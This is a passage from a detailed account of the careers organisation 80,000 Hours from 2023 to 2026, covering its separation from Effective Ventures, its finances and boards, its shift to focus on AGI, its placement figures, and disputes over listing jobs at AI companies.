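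In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours wrote that the long interim period had created uncertainty and made ambitious, long-term planning harder. The team still grew, from the equivalent of 24 full-time people in 2022 to 34 in 2023, and annual costs rose from $6.7 million to $9.1 million. The time people spent with its content grew more slowly, by 19%. Some of the new staff worked on internal systems, and new staff often take a while to produce results, so these figures can't measure the effect of not having a permanent leader.

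Beckstead and MacAskill also left the charity's board in 2023. Both had stayed out of all FTX business since November 2022, and that business turned out to be a large share of the board's work. Beckstead left on 23 August 2023 (Rose and lincolnq, 2023, *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards*). MacAskill resigned on 21 September 2023 (lincolnq, 2023, *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK*). He had meant to wait until the charity found new trustees, but recruitment was slow. Until he resigned, a founder of 80,000 Hours had been legally responsible for overseeing it for more than a decade.

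Two more trustees, Tasha McCauley and Claire Zabel, left in early 2024. Both had wanted to leave about a year earlier but stayed to see the charity through the crisis, according to *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams* (2024).

### The decision to separate

80,000 Hours began studying a separation before the charity decided to break up. 80,000 Hours' *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation* (2023) explains that the organisation had looked into the timing in May 2023 and had considered leaving at various points over the previous three years, so the idea was older than the FTX collapse. In November 2023 the UK trustees decided to make every project independent and to take on no new ones. By then Beckstead and MacAskill had left the board. Robinson announced the plan on 13 December, together with the settlement, and 80,000 Hours published its own announcement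 that month.

80,000 Hours gave three reasons for separating: it wanted a governing structure that fitted its purpose, operations designed around its own staff, and less exposure to the financial, legal and reputational risks of other entities. The first two would have applied without FTX, but the third had become much easier to appreciate after a year in which 80,000 Hours lost its chief executive as a result of FTX's bankruptcy.

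The charities' leaders had similar reasons. Most of the projects wanted to leave. They also disagreed about risk. Some made grants or sought publicity and others did neither, so a policy cautious enough for one could hinder another. A charity that holds a lot of money for many projects is also an attractive target for lawsuits. The trustees worked longer hours than most trustees do, but they had less time for each project than an ordinary board has for its one organisation.

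The case against separating was mainly practical. Each project would have to pay for its own operations, which is hardest for small ones. 80,000 Hours was large enough to manage this, but it needed a new board and more internal staff while it was still looking for a chief executive.

Being a separate legal entity protects 80,000 Hours well against claims arising from somebody else's grants, but it protects its reputation much less. Another scandal in effective altruism would probably still affect 80,000 Hours, since 59% of respondents in a 2024 survey of people involved in the movement named it as important in getting them involved, more than named anything else.

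### One organisation, two legal entities

80,000 Hours moved out of the charity and into two new British entities. The organization says 80,000 Hours Limited is a nonprofit company that runs the website, podcast, job board, one-on-one advice and operations. 80,000 Hours Foundation is a charity that takes donations and owns the intellectual property. The Charity Commission's *80,000 Hours Foundation* dates the foundation's incorporation to 13 June 2024 and its registration as a charity to 7 March 2025.

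Someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why one entity wasn't enough. In *Linkpost 80,000 Hours review 2023 to mid 2025* (2025), a staff member named Inés replied that some of the organisation's work, such as advising people considering for-profit jobs, falls outside what the Commission regards as clearly charitable, so a charity alone couldn't freely do it. A company alone could, but donations to it would be much less tax-efficient. With two entities, donors can give to the charity, which funds only the clearly charitable work.

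The Foundation's registered objects, the purposes for which it may legally spend money, fit this explanation:

- helping people aged up to 25 with career advice and support, "particularly" for careers in the charity, voluntary and non-profit sector
- educating the public about working in that sector, and training people who work in it
- preventing or relieving poverty through research into its causes and remedies

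None of the objects mentions AI. They are also narrower than those of the old charity, whose trustees could pursue any purpose that is charitable in English law and whose objects specifically included education about the ethics of career choices. A 35-year-old engineer who wants advice about joining a for-profit AI company, for example, is too old for the first object, and the job is outside the sector named in the second. The company can advise her, but it would probably have to use money from outside the Foundation. This matters more because the organisation had just announced it would concentrate on AI, where many jobs are at companies.

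80,000 Hours gives 1 April 2025 as the date of the separation, while the old charity's accounts give 31 March. The dates are consistent if 31 March was the last day under the old arrangement and 1 April was the first day under the new one.

The first boards, as 80,000 Hours announced them, had seven members between them:

| Member | Board | Job or earlier ties |
|---|---|---|
| Konstantin Sietzy | Company | Deputy director at the UK government's AI Security Institute |
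| Alex Lawsen | Company | Open Philanthropy; formerly managed advising at 80,000 Hours |
| Joshua Rosenberg | Company | Chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute |
| Emma Abele | Company | Former chief executive of METR, which evaluates AI models |
| Anna Weldon | Both | Chief operating officer of CEA; former Effective Ventures board member |
| Katie Hearsum | Foundation (chair) | Chief operating officer of Longview Philanthropy |
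| Susan Shi | Foundation | General counsel of Effective Ventures, about to move to CEA |

The separation gave 80,000 Hours its own boards, but many of their members came from organisations already connected to it. All three of the Foundation's trustees came from Effective Ventures or from organisations it housed or had housed, including Longview, which was one of its projects until February 2024. Lawsen, who sat on the company's board, worked for the grantmaker that had covered 80% of 80,000 Hours' general budget in late 2023. These people knew the organisation and its field, which is useful on a new board, but the Charity Commission had warned in its inquiry report that conflicts of interest are more likely when a board is small or when a charity deals with organisations in which its trustees have interests.

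The Foundation was still on the register in May 2026, according to OpenCharities' *80,000 Hours Foundation*.

### The old charity winds down

Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025*, which covers the year of the separation, shows that the fund for 80,000 Hours fell from £6,076,665 to £994,653. The fund paid out £5.06 million that year, and its income was minus £18,010 because the charity deducts some central charges from each project's income. The year before, the balance had barely changed, with £4.34 million coming in and £4.39 million going out.

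The accounts also list £1.81 million of grants under 80,000 Hours' activities, up from £47,440 the year before. Effective Ventures doesn't identify the recipients of those grants project by project, or explain why almost £1 million was still in the fund three months after 80,000 Hours had left.

Open Philanthropy gave the charity £7.08 million that year, out of £11.24 million in grants and donations. Its share rose from 47% to 63%, although it gave half as much as the year before. Effective Ventures lists the possible loss of this donor among its main risks. It also disclosed in its accounts that one of its three trustees, Eli Rose, worked for Open Philanthropy and had significant influence over some of Open Philanthropy's funding for the charity's projects.

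The charity as a whole shrank quickly. Its funds fell from £43.3 million to £17.8 million, and its average number of employees fell from 109 to 68. About a third of the fall in funds was an £8.6 million write-down of Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford that the charity had bought in April 2022. It sold the building for £6 million in November 2025.

Longview, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Forethought Foundation left Effective Ventures before 80,000 Hours did. Non-Trivial, a fellowship for teenagers, followed 11 days after 80,000 Hours. CEA was still part of Effective Ventures and was due to merge with EA Funds in July 2025. In its 2023 accounts, Effective Ventures expected to wind down "in 2025 or beyond". In the accounts its trustees approved in January 2026, it expected to release the remaining projects within the coming year and then close, in 2026 or later.

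## Concentrating on AI careers, 2025–2026

On 20 March 2025, less than two weeks before it became independent, 80,000 Hours announced that it would direct its new work towards helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. AI had topped its ranking since 2016, but the podcast still covered various topics and the website's writers spent time on other problems. In its forum announcement, 80,000 Hours wrote that it would do "little to no" research on careers unrelated to AI. It would keep its older articles and interviews online but might promote them less.

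80,000 Hours judged new work by how much it would help AI go better, not by how closely it was related to AI. Advice on preventing pandemics could qualify, for instance, because AI may make it easier to design a dangerous pathogen.

### The argument and its dates

80,000 Hours argued that AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, given how fast AI had been improving and the resources going into it. It said AGI would bring serious risks that few people were working to reduce, so one more person would make a bigger difference there than in a crowded field. Laws and norms on AI were still unsettled, so people who started soon could help shape them. 80,000 Hours concluded that most of the best ways to do good with a career now involved AI, though it didn't think everyone should work on it.

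The argument that few people work on AI risk had weakened since 2017, when Wiblin guessed that there were fewer than 100. 80,000 Hours (2026) puts the number at a few thousand. On the organisation's old scoring scale, a thirtyfold increase in resources lowers a problem's neglectedness score by about three points. If nothing else had changed, AI's lead over global health would have shrunk from 6–8 points to 3–5, and 80,000 Hours used to treat a three-point gap as a close call. But the prospect of AGI arriving sooner had strengthened the case for AI, since people can only prepare before it arrives. Most of the organisation's staff would not have predicted five years earlier that AGI could come so soon.

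In January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade" in the website version of its announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours says it still considers AGI by 2030 plausible but thinks it more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035, and it gives neither period a probability above one half. "Plausible" therefore never meant "probable", and the case for the strategy depends as much on how much harm badly handled AGI would do as on the date.

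### Objections from the movement

The forum debate came after the decision, so critics could not help choose the strategy. 80,000 Hours replied that it had published the strategy partly so that other organisations could assess it and adjust their own plans.

One commenter, Rocky, was excited about the new direction but wanted 80,000 Hours to pursue it under another name and keep at least a small version of the old service. Rocky argued that newer groups couldn't quickly replace thirteen years of public trust and search-engine rankings. Rocky also argued that people who work on nuclear weapons or pandemics would be essential if AGI were close, and that a broad careers service could reach them even if they didn't believe AGI was close.

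A staff member answered that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still create one. But the staff member said that a second brand wouldn't produce more staff, and that the existing site didn't reflect how urgent its authors thought AI was. The staff member also saw less of a break with the past than Rocky did, because 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first for years and would keep its general career guide. This is a good answer to the proposal for a second brand, but a weaker one to the request for a small version of the old service, since some of that service took little work to run. 80,000 Hours had written in the announcement that listing jobs outside AI took little effort away from finding AI jobs.

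Another commenter, Håkon Harnes, worried about losing an adviser that people saw as fairly neutral. He pointed out that many people come to effective altruism through global health or animal welfare and become interested in AI only later, so newcomers who find AI risk too speculative might now leave at the start. Arden Koehler, who runs the website team, guessed that 80,000 Hours would bring at least slightly fewer people into the movement than it otherwise would have. She had dropped an update of its article on building effective altruism so that she could work on AI. But in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, she argued that her team should keep teaching the movement's ideas and encouraging people to join.

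*The soul of EA is in trouble*, a forum essay, describes a wider drift from effective altruism into AI safety among people who think the movement's ideas have already served their purpose. Its author took the new strategy as a sign that 80,000 Hours considered the analysis finished. Koehler denied this. She wrote that Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, had recently spent several weeks comparing problems within AI, such as AI-assisted coups, systems that pursue goals of their own, and the welfare of digital minds. This comparison covered a much narrower range of problems than before.

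Harnes also asked what would happen to the organisation's credibility if AI became impressive but levelled off before it was transformative. A third commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to promise to return to its broader work if, for example, investment in AI fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated test by 2030.

80,000 Hours has not made such a promise. In the announcement, it wrote that new information about AI's likely path, or about its own ability to help, could make it reconsider. It planned to identify warning signs, but said it would have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course. Its 2026 strategy adds only that it would change its priorities if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't easily tell what evidence would count against the strategy. In 2026, for instance, 80,000 Hours moved its date for AGI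 later and then narrowed its focus further. It had reasons for both, but if it had published a commitment in 2025, readers could tell whether it had expected to treat a later date as a reason to broaden again.

### Costs, videos and advertising

80,000 Hours had grown quickly before the change of strategy:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 14.7 | 16.1 | 24.1 | 34.0 | 36.8 |
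| Costs ($ million) | 3.15 | 3.41 | 6.66 | 9.09 | 10.38 |
| Hours people spent with its content | – | – | 445,955 | 531,374 | 578,733 |
| Applications for advice | 909 | 2,193 | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Jobs listed | 1,820 | 3,212 | 4,317 | 5,210 | 5,498 |

80,000 Hours' costs rose by 56% between 2022 and 2024, while the hours people spent with its content rose by 30%. A commenter on its forum summary of these figures calculated that each hour had cost $14.9 in 2022 and $18.0 in 2024. This measure is crude because the costs include advising and the job board, which the hours leave out. Advising also became more selective, with about one call for every three applications in 2020 and about one for every seven in 2024.

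By the time 80,000 Hours published its 2025 review, people had spent more than twice as many hours with its content that year as in all of 2024, mostly because of video. 80,000 Hours had decided in mid-2024 to start a video team, and in July 2025 it launched a YouTube channel called AI in Context, hosted by Aric Floyd. The channel's first long video, a 34-minute video about a scenario called AI 2027, got nearly two million views in a week. By May 2026 it had over ten million, according to Koehler, and a second video, about an incident in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", had over three million.

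These audiences are very large for a careers charity. But 80,000 Hours wants the videos to change careers as well as opinions, and when it published its 2025 review it hadn't yet chosen how to measure that. It also suspected that people who watched its podcast on YouTube were less engaged than its other listeners.

80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, and its newsletter subscribers doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, to 562,535. The campaign met or exceeded expectations by most of its own measures, but an internal analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the adverts weren't attracting especially promising people cheaply enough. 80,000 Hours decided to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. Website visits then fell and newsletter growth slowed, mainly because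 of the cut, according to its *Half-year update*.

The website team published new articles on AI-enabled power grabs, catastrophic misuse of AI and the gradual loss of human influence. Advisers started approaching people who could soon contribute to AI safety, instead of only waiting for applications. The podcast team began hiring hosts to release more interviews about AI.

### What the placement figures measure

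80,000 Hours paused its headhunting service in January 2021 and restarted it in 2023. An employer describes a job, and the team searches its database and sends back a list of candidates. A search used to take two to five hours of staff time. In April 2025 the team introduced an automated version that takes about five minutes. Later that year, however, it put more effort into searches done by staff with help from AI, because it had decided that a few excellent lists for the best employers were more valuable than many good ones.

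From 2023 until the 2025 review, the team carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 placements that it thought the searches had influenced, or about one for every 20 searches. The true number may be higher, because employers take time to hire and don't always report back.

According to the review, 80,000 Hours found 15 cases for 2025 in which the employer hired somebody it wasn't already considering and who hadn't applied by another route. 80,000 Hours said these jobs probably wouldn't have been filled otherwise, but the test shows only that the employer wouldn't have found that particular person. As in MacAskill's example of Sophie, a runner-up might have done the job nearly as well, and the person hired might have taken an equally useful job elsewhere.

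According to De Santis in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*, by August 2026 the service had helped place more than 40 people since the start of 2025. It had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the previous quarter. De Santis also reported that roughly half of the people employers hired for these jobs had never been in the database of more than 16,000 candidates, and gave this as a reason to improve it. The figure also shows that employers often fill these jobs without the team's help.

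80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found a job or another opportunity through its job board in 2024, and it thought the true number could be up to three times higher. It then surveyed 91 organisations on how useful the board was for finding candidates and learned of about 181 more placements. Only 45 gave usable answers on candidate quality. The board had supplied about 21% of their top candidates, though the number of weaker applicants had also grown since 2024.

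These numbers probably undercount the people who found work through the board and overstate its effect. All the vacancies are publicly advertised, so some of those people would have seen them elsewhere, and the employers would usually have hired somebody anyway. A better test would compare the later careers of people who narrowly missed getting advice with those of similar people who got it. 80,000 Hours also warned that its 2025 review was brief and therefore sounded more positive than a fuller one would have.

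### Jobs at AI companies

Many jobs in AI safety are at the companies that build the most advanced AI. This puts 80,000 Hours in an awkward position, because it helps these companies find staff while believing they could cause a catastrophe.

The argument became heated after several safety researchers left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in spring 2024. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) argued that the company no longer deserved free recruitment. He pointed out that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control very advanced AI, but delivered far less and then dissolved the team. It had also used secret agreements to stop former employees criticising it. Raemon accepted that some people might do good there, but only with a lot of skill and a clear plan, and he didn't think a job board was the right way to find them.

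Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, agreed that OpenAI had behaved badly and said he had lost confidence in its priorities. He had already limited OpenAI's listings to roles in information security and direct safety work. But he regarded a listing as a recommendation of the job, not of the company. He argued that even a reckless company wants to keep its models from being stolen, and that the world is safer if it succeeds.

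That argument works well for security jobs, because it doesn't require trust in OpenAI. Safety research is harder to judge. Raemon asked how Barnes would know if OpenAI was calling work "alignment" when it mostly improved the company's products. Barnes relied largely on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams, which he didn't expect to be straightforward lies, and said he would reconsider if a team's published research didn't match. Critics thought this was far too trusting after the secret agreements. Others replied that OpenAI's recent papers were real safety research, whatever the company did with them.

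Another commenter asked who would benefit from the listing. OpenAI is famous, so someone who first hears of its vacancies from a job board is unlikely to be the shrewd insider Barnes hoped to place. A listing may mainly reassure undecided people. Barnes kept the jobs but reworded the notes beside them, which already linked to 80,000 Hours' article on working at AI companies.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) answers "it's complicated". It recommends considering jobs in safety research, security, some governance work and designing safety policies. It advises against most other jobs, including building more powerful models, marketing, fundraising and sales, for anyone who doesn't greatly trust the company's leaders. It also warns readers not to rely on the argument that somebody else would do the work anyway, which 80,000 Hours had used in 2011 to defend banking.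 A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, that person will probably do more harm than the runner-up.

Barnes applied the same principle in a later thread, after a commenter objected that the board listed dozens of jobs at AI companies, including some in lobbying and in making AI more capable. Barnes replied that the board doesn't list jobs developing AI capabilities at the leading companies. He added that he wouldn't list a job he thought harmful in the hope that the reader who took it would do less damage than someone else.

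80,000 Hours still held in 2026 that a listing endorses the job and not the employer. According to its policy, staff normally look at a job's details for less than a minute if they know the organisation and the type of work. That is long enough to distinguish a security engineer from a salesperson, but probably not to tell whether a safety team does what its name suggests, so the critics' objection still stands for jobs on safety teams.

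### 80,000 Hours in 2026

In July 2026 the job board also stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) attributes the change to models released since late 2025 having improved faster than Barnes, the board's manager, expected. He thought it quite plausible that AI would transform the world within five years, and unlikely that this would go well by default. He no longer believed that jobs in those three fields were the best use of an experienced person's time.

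He kept junior jobs in the same fields, mainly because they teach useful skills. He said openly that he hoped people who took them would later work on AI, though employers such as malaria charities may not have this in mind when they hire them.

Barnes expected to lose few readers. Since the change of strategy in 2025, 88% of users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to AI, and 8% only or mostly on other jobs. But the job board had made AI jobs more prominent during that period, which partly explains the figures. He also argued that skills in operations or communications transfer between causes. This is true for many people, but less so for senior specialists in vaccines or animal law, and the change affected senior people most. Barnes accepted that he could be wrong. He had coordinated with three other job boards so that they could support the organisations he was dropping, and he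 linked to those boards from his own.

The website continued to cover a broader range of topics than the job board. In September 2026, the menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed AI careers first but still included factory farming, global health and climate change among the "core problems" and earning to give among the "top paths".

80,000 Hours had 50 staff by early 2026, of whom 15 worked in operations and 12 in advising, headhunting and the job board. The operations team had grown partly because it had taken over work from Effective Ventures, and it was preparing for the first audit since the separation. In May 2026 the organisation advertised eight more positions, with salaries from $90,000 to $253,000. Asked why it had only 50 staff after 15 years, Koehler said that it had probably been too cautious about hiring and that changes of chief executive had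 made growth harder.

80,000 Hours' largest funder was still Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It wasn't raising money when it wrote its 2025 review. It then replaced its long reviews with shorter updates every six months. As of September 2026, the latest update on its *Organisational reviews* page covered the second half of 2025.

Todd wrote a new edition of the career guide, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, which Penguin Random House scheduled for late May 2026. It has two new chapters on AI, one on the job market and one on why AI is the most pressing problem. In *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*, 80,000 Hours presents the book as an answer to readers who wonder whether AI will take the jobs it recommends. The organisation had signed the contract before it changed its strategy, and went ahead with the book because it expected a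 general guide to reach more people.

Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that effective altruism had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. 80,000 Hours has such ties. It advertises some of the companies' jobs, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours discloses this in a note to its article on AI companies, where it recommends something Karnofsky wrote. The article also reports that an outside monitoring project gave Anthropic the highest score for avoiding extreme risks. This doesn't show that a funder influenced the advice, but a reader deciding whether to work at Anthropic has good reason to want an opinion from someone without the connection.

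80,000 Hours has also published proposals that the companies would probably dislike. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, published six days after Williams's essay, Wiblin (2026) called on the public to press governments to slow the race towards superintelligence. He thought the American government could stop it fairly easily if it wanted to, because only a few thousand experts know how to do the work and the necessary machines come from a handful of factories. He hoped for a treaty with China and mentioned sabotage of Chinese projects as a last resort.

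Wiblin was writing for people who can't change jobs, an unusual audience for a careers organisation. He wrote that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing too fast, but that few of these people treat it as a top political issue. He proposed seven projects to change that, starting with telling friends and colleagues about their worries, posting about them on social media and contacting elected representatives. He guessed that the public combined probably had more influence than the AI companies.
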